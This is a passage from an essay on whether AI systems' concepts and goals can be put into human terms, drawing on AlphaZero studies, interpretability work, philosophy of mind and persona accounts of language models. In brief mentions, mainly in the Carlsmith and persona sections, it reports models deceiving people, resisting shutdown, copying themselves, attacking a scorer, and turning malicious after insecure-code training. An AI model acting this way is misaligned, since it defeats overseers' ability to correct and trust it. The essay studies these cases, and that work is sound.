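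Researchers can read every number in a neural network exactly, repeat any run and change the network at any point, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Kuhn could not examine Aristotle's thinking this way. But his texts were in a language that people could already read, while researchers have no ready-made guide to what a network's activity means.

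The comparison with Kuhn also assumes that the system has the concept in question. A concept can explain what something does even if that thing lacks it. Toddlers often refuse bitter vegetables, and one explanation is that bitterness in plants is often a sign of poison, but a toddler doesn't need the concept of poison to refuse them. A system can also have a concept that plays no part in what it is doing, as when a language model that knows the rules of cricket fills in a tax form. If an AI system lacks the concept that would explain its behaviour, researchers won't find that concept by looking inside the system, and they are back in Lavoisier's position.

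### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

The most direct evidence that AI systems have concepts people lack comes from board games. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game astonished expert players. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suggest that AlphaGo may have recognised a general pattern that people had not thought of. But one move is weak evidence, because a program can also find a surprising move by calculating further ahead.

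Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas in AlphaZero that apply to many chess positions. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and its search procedure explores how the game might continue.

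Schut and colleagues assume that the network stores a concept as a direction in its activity. The activity in one layer is a list of numbers (16,384 in one of the layers they searched), and a direction is another list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position.

To find such directions, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that it had considered. If the chosen plan brings more of something onto the board, the score for that thing should be higher along the chosen line. At each move, the direction **v** should satisfy

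**v** · **z**⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻,

where **z**⁺ is the network's activity on the chosen line and **z**⁻ its activity on a worse one. For a plan that avoids something, the inequality runs the other way.

Suppose the activity had only three numbers, and that at one move the chosen line gives (2, 0, 5) and a worse line gives (1, 4, 2). The direction (1, 0, 0) scores these lines 2 and 1, and the direction (0, 0, 1) scores them 5 and 2. Both directions fit, because both score the chosen line higher. At the next move, the chosen line gives (1, 3, 4) and a worse line gives (3, 1, 1). Of the two directions, only (0, 0, 1) still fits, because (1, 0, 0) now scores the worse line higher. With thousands of numbers, many directions can fit, so the method searches for one that uses as few of the numbers as possible.

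Many of the resulting directions represented ideas that chess players already know, or fitted only one position. Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove these. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to another program. For each concept, they collected example positions and found an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the finished program's move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained this version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. It improved more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so it was learning something specific to the concept. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

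The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in the grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of every 1,000 original candidates, 17 or 18 would have passed both filters.

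A concept that passes the second filter is new compared with what people have played, but they may already have thought of it. A grandmaster could have had the idea for years and rarely found a chance to use it. Schut and colleagues wanted a numerical test because, as they acknowledge, judging novelty from a human point of view is partly subjective.

### What the grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

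| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four did better afterwards. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

The published account describes no control group of players, although the experiment with the weaker program had a comparable control. A grandmaster who studied a dozen random surprises from AlphaZero's games might also have learned to expect strange moves and found more of them. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players at this level already look for unobvious ideas habitually, which makes the effect less likely but doesn't rule it out. Their study had only four players, and they call the result a proof of concept. Hewitt and colleagues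 make the stronger claim that the experiment showed the concepts to be "alien, but learnable". The scores are consistent with that claim, but also with the more ordinary explanation that the players had got used to AlphaZero's style.

Two puzzles illustrate one of these unfamiliar concepts. In the first, most players would develop a bishop to a sensible square. AlphaZero first puts it on a different square, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then moves it to the sensible one. This seems to waste a move, but the pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king. In one continuation, White can later sacrifice the queen, the most valuable piece, and still be better, while the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn hadn't advanced. In the second puzzle, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king.

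Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing pieces, but Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero combines such ideas in a new way. They can illustrate the concept with examples but can't define it exactly, and they admit that it is not obvious what the two puzzles have in common. One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before seeing AlphaZero's solutions and two of four afterwards. If the improvement was real, the grandmaster had begun to learn the concept from examples, without a word or a definition for it.

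The study provides little evidence about how many concepts people would be unable to learn. The filters selected for concepts that a weaker program could learn quickly, and the method could find only concepts that the network stores as a single direction. The pupils were also among the best chess players in the world, and a beginner would probably learn nothing from the same puzzles.

### Do networks arrive at the same concepts as people?

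AlphaZero also has many concepts that people do have. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the representations the network formed during training. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so it can't have copied these concepts from people. The most natural explanation is that certain ways of grouping positions help any player win at chess.

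This agreement may hold only up to a point. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They tried to read six human concepts, such as control of the centre, from the activity in each layer. Accuracy reached 85% in the early layers but fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strong play. They describe the deeper representations as alien. But the network may have dropped information about the centre after using it, or stored it in a form that the tests miss, so the fall in accuracy does not by itself show that unfamiliar concepts have replaced the human ones.

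In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that neural networks are converging on the same representations. They reasoned that pictures and texts both come from the same world, and that as a network learns more tasks, fewer ways of representing the world work for all of them. To test this, they gave pictures to vision models and the captions to language models. For each picture and its caption, they listed the ten other items that each model represented most similarly, then measured how much the two models' lists overlapped. Better language models overlapped more with the vision models. The best score was about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, so fewer than two of the ten items matched on average. With about a thousand items, chance would give roughly 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates weak agreement or strong agreement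 hidden by noise.

Later tests have given mixed results. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues at Cornell built a program that translates between the representations of different text models. It worked well without any information about which representations came from the same text. That would be very hard if the models organised texts in unrelated ways. In 2026 Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić found that the usual measures of similarity tend to rise as networks get bigger, whether or not the networks have more in common. When they corrected for this, most of the apparent overall convergence disappeared, but vision and language models still tended to place the same items near each other.

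Even if networks converged perfectly on the same concepts, people might not share them. Two chess programs trained separately might both discover AlphaZero's strange bishop move, and chess players would still find it strange. Convergence makes AI systems easier to understand only if people have converged on the same concepts too. McGrath and colleagues' result bears on this more directly than comparisons between machines, because it compares a machine with people.

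### What a language model can put into words

Researchers can ask language models questions, which they can't do with AlphaZero. A model's answer is useful only if the relevant representations can affect what it says. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which representations can. They work at Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude.

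Gurnee and colleagues used a tool they call the Jacobian lens. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that the lens measures how a pattern of activity affects what the model eventually says, averaged over many contexts. This identifies the concepts the model is ready to put into words, even if it never does. Gurnee and colleagues call this set of representations the J-space.

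The J-space seems to matter most for reasoning. According to a summary by Anthropic, once "France" is active there, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still talked normally but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions. Speaking fluently, using correct grammar and recalling simple facts mostly don't involve the J-space.

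The company was studying its own model but invited outside comment. Dehaene and Naccache (2026, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*), neuroscientists whose theory of human consciousness inspired the work, discussed it with one of the researchers several times in late May and early June 2026, and the report changed partly in response to their questions. Their involvement was closer to peer review than to an independent replication of the experiments.

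If an AI agent's goal works through the J-space, researchers have a good chance of finding words for it. A goal that requires planning several steps ahead plausibly does, because the J-space carries the intermediate steps of reasoning. A habit that training has built into the rest of the network might never appear in the J-space but could still shape what the agent does, much as grammar shapes what people say.

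People may easily describe something that a model can't report. Most English speakers say "a lovely old wooden table" and never "a wooden old lovely table", but few besides linguists can state the rule. A model may also say a word readily without using the word's ordinary concept. The lens works through effects on the model's output, which is made of existing words and parts of words. If Claude had a concept with no word, the lens might show several loosely related words or nothing recognisable. So the J-space is a good place to look for goals that people can already name, but it is less reliable for finding other goals.

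### Reasons to expect familiar concepts

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks that advanced AI systems will probably share most human concepts. In Wentworth (2024), *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the world itself makes some ways of summarising it useful to almost any learner. For example, a physicist who wants to predict what a litre of hot water will do to a lump of ice can ignore the motions of some 10²⁵ molecules and use one number, the water's temperature. An AI system making the same prediction would have good reason to use temperature too.

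The history of science gives this idea some support. Physicists who started from engines and those who started from molecules arrived at matching values for entropy. But convergence can take a long time. The Florentine experimenters did not distinguish heat from temperature, even though they had excellent thermometers, and Ampère and Faraday explored the same electrical effects but formed incompatible concepts. A concept can be natural in Wentworth's sense even if a given learner has not reached it.

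Wentworth's hypothesis also has more to do with translating human concepts into an AI system's terms than with translating the system's concepts into human ones. He writes that if it holds, most human concepts can be translated into the system's terms without the translation becoming extremely long. This could be true even if the system had many other concepts that people lacked. AlphaZero, for example, seems to have both human chess concepts and some of its own. Someone who wants an AI system to understand an instruction needs the first kind of translation, but finding out what the system is aiming at requires the second. The hypothesis helps with the second only if the goal is among the shared concepts.

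The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a reason to think that AI systems' goals might depend on human concepts. Language models are first trained on huge amounts of human writing, so they learn what people mean by "helpfulness" and "honesty" long before they become capable agents. If a model already has these concepts when later training shapes its motives, those motives are more likely to use them. He contrasts this with evolution, which could not have made early humans want to maximise their genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. He grants that a system can understand honesty without caring about it.

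Carlsmith also notes that AI systems have so far misbehaved mostly for reasons people could follow. Models have deceived people, resisted being shut down and tried to copy themselves elsewhere, often to do something as familiar as finishing a task. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of a model pursuing a strange goal. He wrote this before the attack on Hugging Face, but METR's later explanation of the attack also involves a motive most people can understand, wanting to know how a scorer works.

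It is hard to tell how reassuring this should be, because, as with METR's tally, investigators may have had only familiar motives to suggest. Carlsmith notes a similar problem with studies of what happens inside models, because researchers are more likely to find and report representations that they recognise. He also thinks it quite plausible that the motives of current systems would look very strange to anyone who really understood them. (He is less worried by this than some, because he thinks that an AI system with strange motives could still follow instructions safely.)

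Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a more general conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the methods a neural network has learned whenever those methods work on new cases. They start from the premise that a network can handle new cases only by using regularities in the world. A regularity allows a shorter description, as when the equation for a pendulum replaces a long table of its positions. So the network contains something to explain, and the explanation should be simpler than a list of everything the network does.

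This makes it likely that a compact description exists, but not that people could understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves give the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original document but no easier to follow. They argue that research on the inner workings of networks can't succeed unless the principle is true. That gives researchers a good reason to hope it is true, but it isn't evidence. The principle allows for concepts that people do not have yet, but implies that people could learn them, as the grandmasters may have done.

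### Reasons to expect unfamiliar ones

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone, expects much less overlap. In Wentworth's reconstruction, he rejects natural abstraction and expects AI systems to think in fundamentally alien terms, at least where it matters. Wentworth thinks this view has about a 10–20% chance of being right.

Wentworth considers an extreme case in which no faithful translation of "human" fits inside an AI system. The system could then care about something roughly like humans and replace people with things that fit its own concept better. Researchers who looked inside would find activity that correlated with human concepts in familiar cases but not in new ones. Wentworth thinks the realistic danger is less extreme. A faithful translation would exist, but it would be so long that a small error could matter a great deal.

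A commenter under Wentworth's post, whom another commenter identifies as Yudkowsky, predicts that the concepts of people and AI systems will agree somewhat about electrons and other parts of nature, less about actions and what one can do with things, and least about anything that involves the thinker's own workings. "Easy to understand" is an example of this last kind of concept. People find things easy or hard partly because thinking takes them effort. An AI system might have nothing that corresponds to effort and might instead sort problems by which of seven methods work on them.

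If this is right, the example of temperature is a poor guide to goals. Many human goals concern actions and inner states, such as staying comfortable or not being bored. An AI system's goals might likewise concern facts about its own processing that have no human counterpart. One reply is that a system needs concepts of human effort and boredom to predict people well, whether or not it has anything similar itself. This is a good reason to expect AI systems to understand human goals, but not to expect people to have the concepts that AI systems apply to themselves.

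The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that everyday kinds such as dogs and chairs will probably stay recognisable, because there may be no better way to identify dogs than by the features people already use. Physics and mathematics are more likely to produce unfamiliar concepts, as they have among humans, and so are specialised activities. Nobody would have invented the concept of a pawn without a game to use it in. An AI system that spends much of its training on tasks scored by a program could likewise form concepts that are useful for earning high scores and little else, and that most people would never have needed.

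### Will the gap close as systems improve?

Hewitt and colleagues describe an optimistic view on which the remaining differences between human and machine concepts will shrink on their own as models improve. Language models once struggled to write a coherent paragraph, and now they write poems and code. On this view, people and machines have come to share more concepts as these abilities have grown.

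They reply that this trend could hold only while machines were catching up with people. Once a system can do things that people can't, it is likely to have ideas that people lack. They also point to small changes to a prompt that mean nothing to a human reader but make a model behave completely differently. Nobody has found a way to reason about why these changes work.

The first part of the reply is plausible but not conclusive, because a system can outperform people without having new concepts, as a pocket calculator does at arithmetic. Schut and colleagues list raw computing power and new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as possible sources of superhuman ability, alongside knowledge that people lack. Lomasov and colleagues found that human concepts were harder to read in the layers that contribute more to strong play. This fits the prediction of a widening gap, but they compared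 layers of one network, while the prediction is about weaker and stronger systems.

The kind of training probably matters as well as ability. AlphaZero learned entirely by trial and error, and it kept unusual ideas because they won games. A language model first learns to imitate human writing, which rewards it for using human concepts. Developers then train it further by trial and error, which rewards any concept that works, familiar or not. If this later stage comes to dominate, AlphaZero may become a better guide to language models than it is now, even without a large increase in their ability.

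People's concepts can also change. Hewitt and colleagues want people to expand what they know, using new words for the concepts that machines use. Whether the gap widens therefore depends partly on how quickly people can learn, and almost the only measurements of that come from the four grandmasters.

### A new chess concept is not a new goal

None of this shows that an AI system has a goal that people can't describe. AlphaZero's training rewarded it for winning or at least drawing, and anyone who knows chess can describe those outcomes. Its unusual concepts are about how to win. Similarly, a customer may not know a locksmith's techniques but still knows that the locksmith is trying to open the door.

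Unfamiliar methods could still lead to unfamiliar goals. A system can only aim at what it can represent. As *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* puts it, a machine that wants paperclips needs a model of the world with paperclips in it. Schut and colleagues assume that AlphaZero has temporary aims within a game besides winning, such as capturing a certain piece or controlling more of the board. Some of these aims may be to reach kinds of position that no chess player has a concept for, and AlphaZero would pursue them only because they help it win.

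Training can sometimes turn a means into an end. The agent in the first section's example went on collecting shields after the monsters were gone, because shields had been useful for most of its training. Carlsmith mentions a similar explanation for why some AI systems appear interested in survival or power. Both are useful for many tasks, and a system might come to want them for their own sake. If the useful thing were a kind of situation that people had no concept for, the resulting goal would be equally hard to describe. Nobody has reported a clear case of this.

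To show that an AI system's goal depends on a concept people lack, researchers would first have to find a representation that predicts which outcomes the system brings about, including in situations not used to find it. They would also have to show that familiar concepts, alone or in combination, predict those outcomes less well. Otherwise a descriptive phrase would be enough to describe the goal, as it is for METR's agents.

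Researchers would then need to work out whether the representation is part of the agent's goal or only a means to it. One way is to suppress the representation and watch what changes. If someone suppressed AlphaZero's concept of provoking a pawn, it would presumably play worse chess but still try to win. An agent whose goal depended on the suppressed representation should remain just as competent but pursue something else, or nothing in particular. The results could be messy, because the same representation might be both part of the goal and a means to it.

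Another way is to change the situation so that the unfamiliar thing no longer helps with anything else the agent is known to want. Arghal and colleagues did this with an ordinary object when they removed the locked door and left the key. For AlphaZero, the test would be a position where it could either arrange its pieces in the unfamiliar way or checkmate immediately. If it regularly passed up the checkmate, there would be reason to doubt that it only wanted to win. Schut and colleagues did not test for this because they assumed that AlphaZero was playing to win, and they wanted to learn how it did so.

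## Might the concept of a goal itself need replacing?

Removing the door from the grid world, or offering AlphaZero an immediate checkmate, can show what a system is aiming at only if it is aiming at something. "Goal" might be the wrong kind of term for whatever makes these systems act as they do. Cavendish could not have weighed the phlogiston in a metal even with a better balance, because metals contain no phlogiston. *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (Churchland, 1981) argues that beliefs and desires may not exist either, even in people.

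### Churchland's case against beliefs and desires

Philosophers use "folk psychology" for the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. Churchland treats it as a theory with laws that people learn without studying them. For example, someone who wants a beer and believes there is one in the fridge will go to the fridge, unless they want something else more. Churchland thinks this theory is so badly wrong that neuroscience will replace it, including its concepts of belief and desire.

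He finds its record poor. It explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory or how a child manages to hit a moving car with a snowball. The ancient Greeks used much the same version, so it has hardly improved in over two thousand years. It also has no clear connection with physics, chemistry and biology, which connect well with one another.

Many philosophers answer that a desire is any state that plays a certain role, such as combining with beliefs to produce action, whatever it is made of. Churchland replies that chemists could have saved phlogiston in the same way, by calling a substance "rich in phlogiston" if it is disposed to burn or to turn into a calx, whatever it is made of. Charcoal and tin would have fit this definition, but it would not have explained what happens when they burn.

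His reply shows that defining a term by its role is not enough. But Johannsen also defined the gene by its role, and geneticists used his word to count genes and put them in order. So whether "goal" is more like "gene" or "phlogiston" depends on what people can predict with it.

van der Burg and Eardley (2000), in *Does the Man on the Clapham Omnibus have a Labcoat*, think that Churchland's argument is valid but that folk psychology is not an empirical theory, so neuroscience has nothing to refute. Whatever the merits of this for people, it is less persuasive for AI systems. When METR's reviewers said what OpenAI's agents wanted, they were offering a hypothesis that more evidence could overturn.

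Jerry Fodor defended folk psychology by pointing to how well it predicts what people do. Suppose a stranger phones from a distant city and invites you to give a lecture on Tuesday. You say you will be on the three o'clock flight, and on Tuesday the stranger is waiting at the airport. Nobody could have predicted this by studying the stranger's neurons. Churchland could answer that a theory can predict well even if it refers to something that does not exist, as when Laplace used caloric to predict the speed of sound.

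Daniel Dennett's view makes this answer less damaging, because he does not think a goal has to be a separate thing inside the head. He imagined a Martian who can predict the movement of every particle on Earth. A woman answers the phone, learns that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner, and asks him to pick up some wine. A human who overhears her can predict that a car will soon arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian could predict this too, after an immense calculation, but would miss the fact that the same thing would have happened if the husband had taken another road. Dennett considers the husband's goal real insofar as attributing it to him captures this pattern.

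*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) presents Dennett's approach as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what the system is really like. But in his 1991 essay "Real Patterns", Dennett argues that a pattern is real if someone could use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing them all, even with some errors, and that it exists whether or not anyone notices it.

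### When a change of wording changes the behaviour

Smith and colleagues point out that a language model's apparent beliefs change easily with context, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. Someone who agrees with Churchland could take this as a sign that nothing in the model corresponds to a belief or a desire. Fodor's defence rests on the success of folk psychology with people, so it doesn't settle whether models have beliefs or desires. But people also give different answers when someone rewords a question, and few would conclude from this that people have no desires.

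On Dennett's view, having a goal is a matter of degree. If a model seems to have one goal in one conversation and a different goal in another, an observer can attribute each goal to the model for that conversation only, as long as the goal predicts a good deal of what the model does in the rest of it. If every new sentence required a new goal, the list of goals would be about as long as a list of the model's actions, and there would be no pattern to capture.

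It also matters which changes affect the behaviour. Arghal and colleagues rotated their grids, reflected them, and swapped the agent's starting point with the goal square. None of these changes significantly affected how well the agent moved, as one would expect if it was trying to reach the square. They also built grids with two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key. An agent trying only to reach the square should pick up the key about half the time, but this one did so 67% of the time. "Trying to reach the square" is still a useful description of the agent, but it does not explain why the agent favoured the route with the key.

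### Do language models work harder for what they prefer?

When researchers ask language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, the choices often form a consistent ranking, which is sometimes disturbing, as when it places people of some nationalities above others. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether such preferences motivate models to do anything besides make more choices of this kind.

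They gave seven models choices about saving people of different religions or nationalities, saving animals, and adopting political policies. From each model's choices they estimated a utility for every outcome, a number for how strongly the model prefers it. In the usual form of the method, the probability of choosing outcome *i* over outcome *j* is

Φ((*μᵢ* − *μⱼ*)/√(*σᵢ*² + *σⱼ*²)),

where *μ* is an outcome's average utility, *σ* is how much that utility varies from one choice to the next, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each *σ*² is 0.5, the model should choose *i* about 84% of the time. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices that Zhou and Ackerman had set aside for testing.

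The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three AI judges compared the two pieces without knowing which outcome went with each. Zhou and Ackerman collected 8,400 such pairs and ran further comparisons that changed something else in the prompt.

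| Difference between the two prompts | Judges preferred the first (ties left out) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Urged to do well / not urged | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" / told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Outcome it ranks high / outcome it ranks low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Harmful outcome / no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Urging the models improved their work, so they can't already have been doing their best, and the judges could evidently tell better work from worse. Yet the outcomes the models preferred made little or no difference to the quality of their work. Wider gaps in utility did not change this, and neither did letting the models reason before writing their essays.

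People usually work harder for outcomes they prefer, but these models do not, even though their preference rankings predict their other choices very well. In Dennett's terms, the rankings are a real pattern, but a narrower one than what people mean by desires. A simpler explanation is that the models did not believe the prize was real. Few people would believe that winning an essay competition could save a thousand lives. The models did write worse when the promised outcome was harmful, so they were not ignoring the prize altogether, but training them to avoid harm could cause that reaction whether or not they expected the prize to be real. Zhou and Ackerman also did not test the most advanced models.

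Other studies give mixed evidence. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) inferred models' preferences from questionnaires and from strategic games, and found that models gave one objective high weight in the questionnaires but much less in the games. By contrast, *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task leads to a donation, how persistently models work at it depends on who receives the money. If that holds for recipients a model merely likes less, and not only for those it was trained to avoid, the preference would be working as a desire should.

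### Attributing beliefs works better

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran a similar test for beliefs. They asked nine models about patients who might have kidney disease, players who might secretly be the werewolf in a game of Werewolf, and social science experiments that might come out either way. They asked about each case in 16 ways, sometimes asking how likely something was and sometimes asking for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet.

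If a model has something like a belief about a case, a single number *z* between 0 and 1 should account for all 16 answers. For yes-or-no decisions, Smolin and Wilder assumed that

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* + *β* log(*z*/(1 − *z*)),

where *p* is the probability that the model says yes, and *α* and *β* are constants that they estimated for each prompt. With *α* = 1.39 and *β* = 2, for example, a model whose *z* is one-third says yes half the time. It says yes 80% of the time if *z* is one-half and 20% of the time if *z* is one-fifth. A larger *β* would make the switch from no to yes more abrupt.

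They inferred *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable and tended to decide differently when the same odds were presented as a bet instead of as a rule to follow. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest model.

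This is good evidence that "belief" is a useful term for capable models, at least for single decisions of this kind. It is weaker evidence about goals, because the researchers were testing for beliefs and supplied the desires themselves in most of the decision prompts, by specifying the odds, costs or threshold the model should use.

They also tested whether these beliefs belonged to the model or to a particular run. They had two models reason about each case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. So some of what an observer would call a model's belief belongs to a particular run rather than to the model in general.

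### Describing models as players of characters

If beliefs can belong to a single run, perhaps goals can too. In "Simulators" (2022), the pseudonymous writer Janus argued that a language model has no goal of its own in the ordinary sense. Developers first train a model to predict how texts continue, and the people in those texts want different things. Janus compared the model to the laws of physics and the characters in its output to things that obey those laws. The same laws govern a fox chasing a rabbit and the rabbit running away, but the laws don't have either animal's goal.

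Janus's account predicts that the same model will pursue opposite goals if its prompts set up opposing characters, and that it will continue a weak student's essay with a weak student's mistakes, even if it could do better. Someone who attributes one goal to the whole model would instead expect signs of that goal in everything the model writes.

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds applied a similar idea to chatbots in "Role play with large language models" (2023). They describe a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot is supposed to have thought of an object. A person who plays honestly has one object in mind throughout. But if someone reruns the chatbot's last answer several times, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers. It had apparently never settled on one. Likewise, there may be no definite answer to what a chatbot was planning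 halfway through a conversation.

But models do settle some things in advance. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) examined models doing multi-step coding tasks. A few attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one place in the text to another, held a representation of the next step before the model began to write it. The researchers could use this representation to describe that step in words. This is evidence of something like an intention, though only for the next step of a task someone else set.

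Shanahan and colleagues thought that a chatbot could still do harm while playing a role. If it plays a swindler and can send emails, its victims lose real money.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic extend these ideas to how training changes a model. They do not claim that the basic idea is new. In their account, a model first learns to simulate many characters, or personas. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. Each training example is then evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

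This leads to predictions that plain goal attribution does not make. Suppose developers train a model to write code with security holes. Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would do this unprompted, and expect the model to become more malicious in general, whereas an observer who thinks in terms of goals might expect it to want to write insecure code. Researchers have found that models trained this way do sometimes express a wish to harm people. If the user asks for insecure code in each training example, writing it no longer suggests malice, and the model does not become more malicious in general. Another model, trained to use old-fashioned names for birds, said that the United States has 38 states, as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

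The two approaches also lead to different readings of an apparent confession. Researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private notes, including words about not revealing a secret goal, and the model continued by writing that the goal was to make paperclips. Under plain goal attribution, this would be some evidence that Claude wants to make paperclips. Marks and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that training ever rewarded such a goal. Making paperclips is a stock example in stories about dangerous AI, so a model asked to continue an AI's secret thoughts would likely mention it.

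### How much do personas explain?

If the Assistant's character explained everything a chatbot did, existing concepts would probably be enough to describe its goals, since Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. They are unsure how much the character does explain. At one extreme, the model only simulates characters, and every goal belongs to one of them. At the other, the model has aims of its own, possibly very strange ones, and plays the Assistant when doing so serves those aims.

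They also describe a possibility in between. If developers reward a model for keeping users in conversation, it might learn to switch to whichever character best holds a user's attention. It would keep people talking as reliably as if that were its goal, although no character in it had that aim. Deception could arise in the same way. A model might have one character who knows about events up to 2025 and another who knows nothing after 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to bring in the second character whenever the Games come up, which would mislead the user even though neither character had lied.

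One experiment counts against the extreme view that the model only simulates. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message offering it one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. The message stopped just before the result, and Claude had to continue the user's words. In one example, heads meant a question about dice and tails meant working out how to poison a city's water. Claude continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while the same model before its later training usually gave the two about equal chances. So the Assistant's preferences can affect text in which the Assistant is not speaking.

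These accounts all keep the concept of a goal but change what the goal is attributed to. This is closer to Black's separation of heat from temperature, which the Florentines had treated as one thing, than to chemists' abandonment of phlogiston. Likewise, the question "What does Claude want?" may have no single answer until someone specifies whether "Claude" means the model, the Assistant or whatever chooses between characters.

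### Ngo's argument for a new set of concepts

Ngo (2026), in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, argues that researchers need to replace more of their concepts than this. He uses "ontology" to mean the basic concepts a group of people use to think about a subject. In machine learning, a goal was traditionally a reward function that somebody had written down, so instructing an AI system in English did not quite make sense. Alignment researchers, who study whether AI systems will do what people intend, cared more about what a system would end up pursuing after training.

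Ngo thinks that alignment researchers wasted effort translating their ideas into machine-learning terms, including in his own 2022 paper, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. One of his examples is "goal misgeneralization", the usual term for cases like the agent that kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. The term implies that there was a correct way to generalise from the training and that the agent failed to do so, but Ngo argues that "correct generalization" is not a well-defined concept.

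A sequence of numbers shows what he might mean. Someone who sees 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 may double the last number and expect 32. But these are also the most regions a circle can be divided into by drawing straight lines between one, two, three, four and five points on its edge, and six points give at most 31. Neither continuation is a mistake, because the first five numbers fit both rules.

The right behavior is clearer in the shield example, because the designers never rewarded shields and so had settled what counted as right once the monsters were gone. Developers of language models often haven't settled what counts as right in new situations. They reward particular answers for being helpful or honest, and may never have considered what helpfulness requires in a situation nobody foresaw. Ngo's criticism is strongest in such cases. Researchers could still use "misgeneralization" for any departure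 from what the developers intended, but only where that intention was definite.

In Ngo's view, people who work in machine learning have since accepted ideas such as giving a model instructions, but have added them to their old concepts without noticing the resulting confusion. He thinks much of the alignment community is now doing something similar with vague concepts such as "scheming", and that real progress comes from developing a different ontology until it can replace the old one. The historical evidence for this is mixed. Lavoisier and his allies replaced a whole vocabulary, but physicists kept the word "entropy" and biologists kept "gene" while much of what they believed about entropy and genes changed.

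One commenter on Ngo's essay objects that researchers should be able to use a working concept of scheming without first defining "alignment". The history of the gene partly supports this, because geneticists counted inherited traits in peas and flies before they knew what a gene was, but researchers who study scheming have nothing as clear to count.

### Could persona accounts turn out to be wrong?

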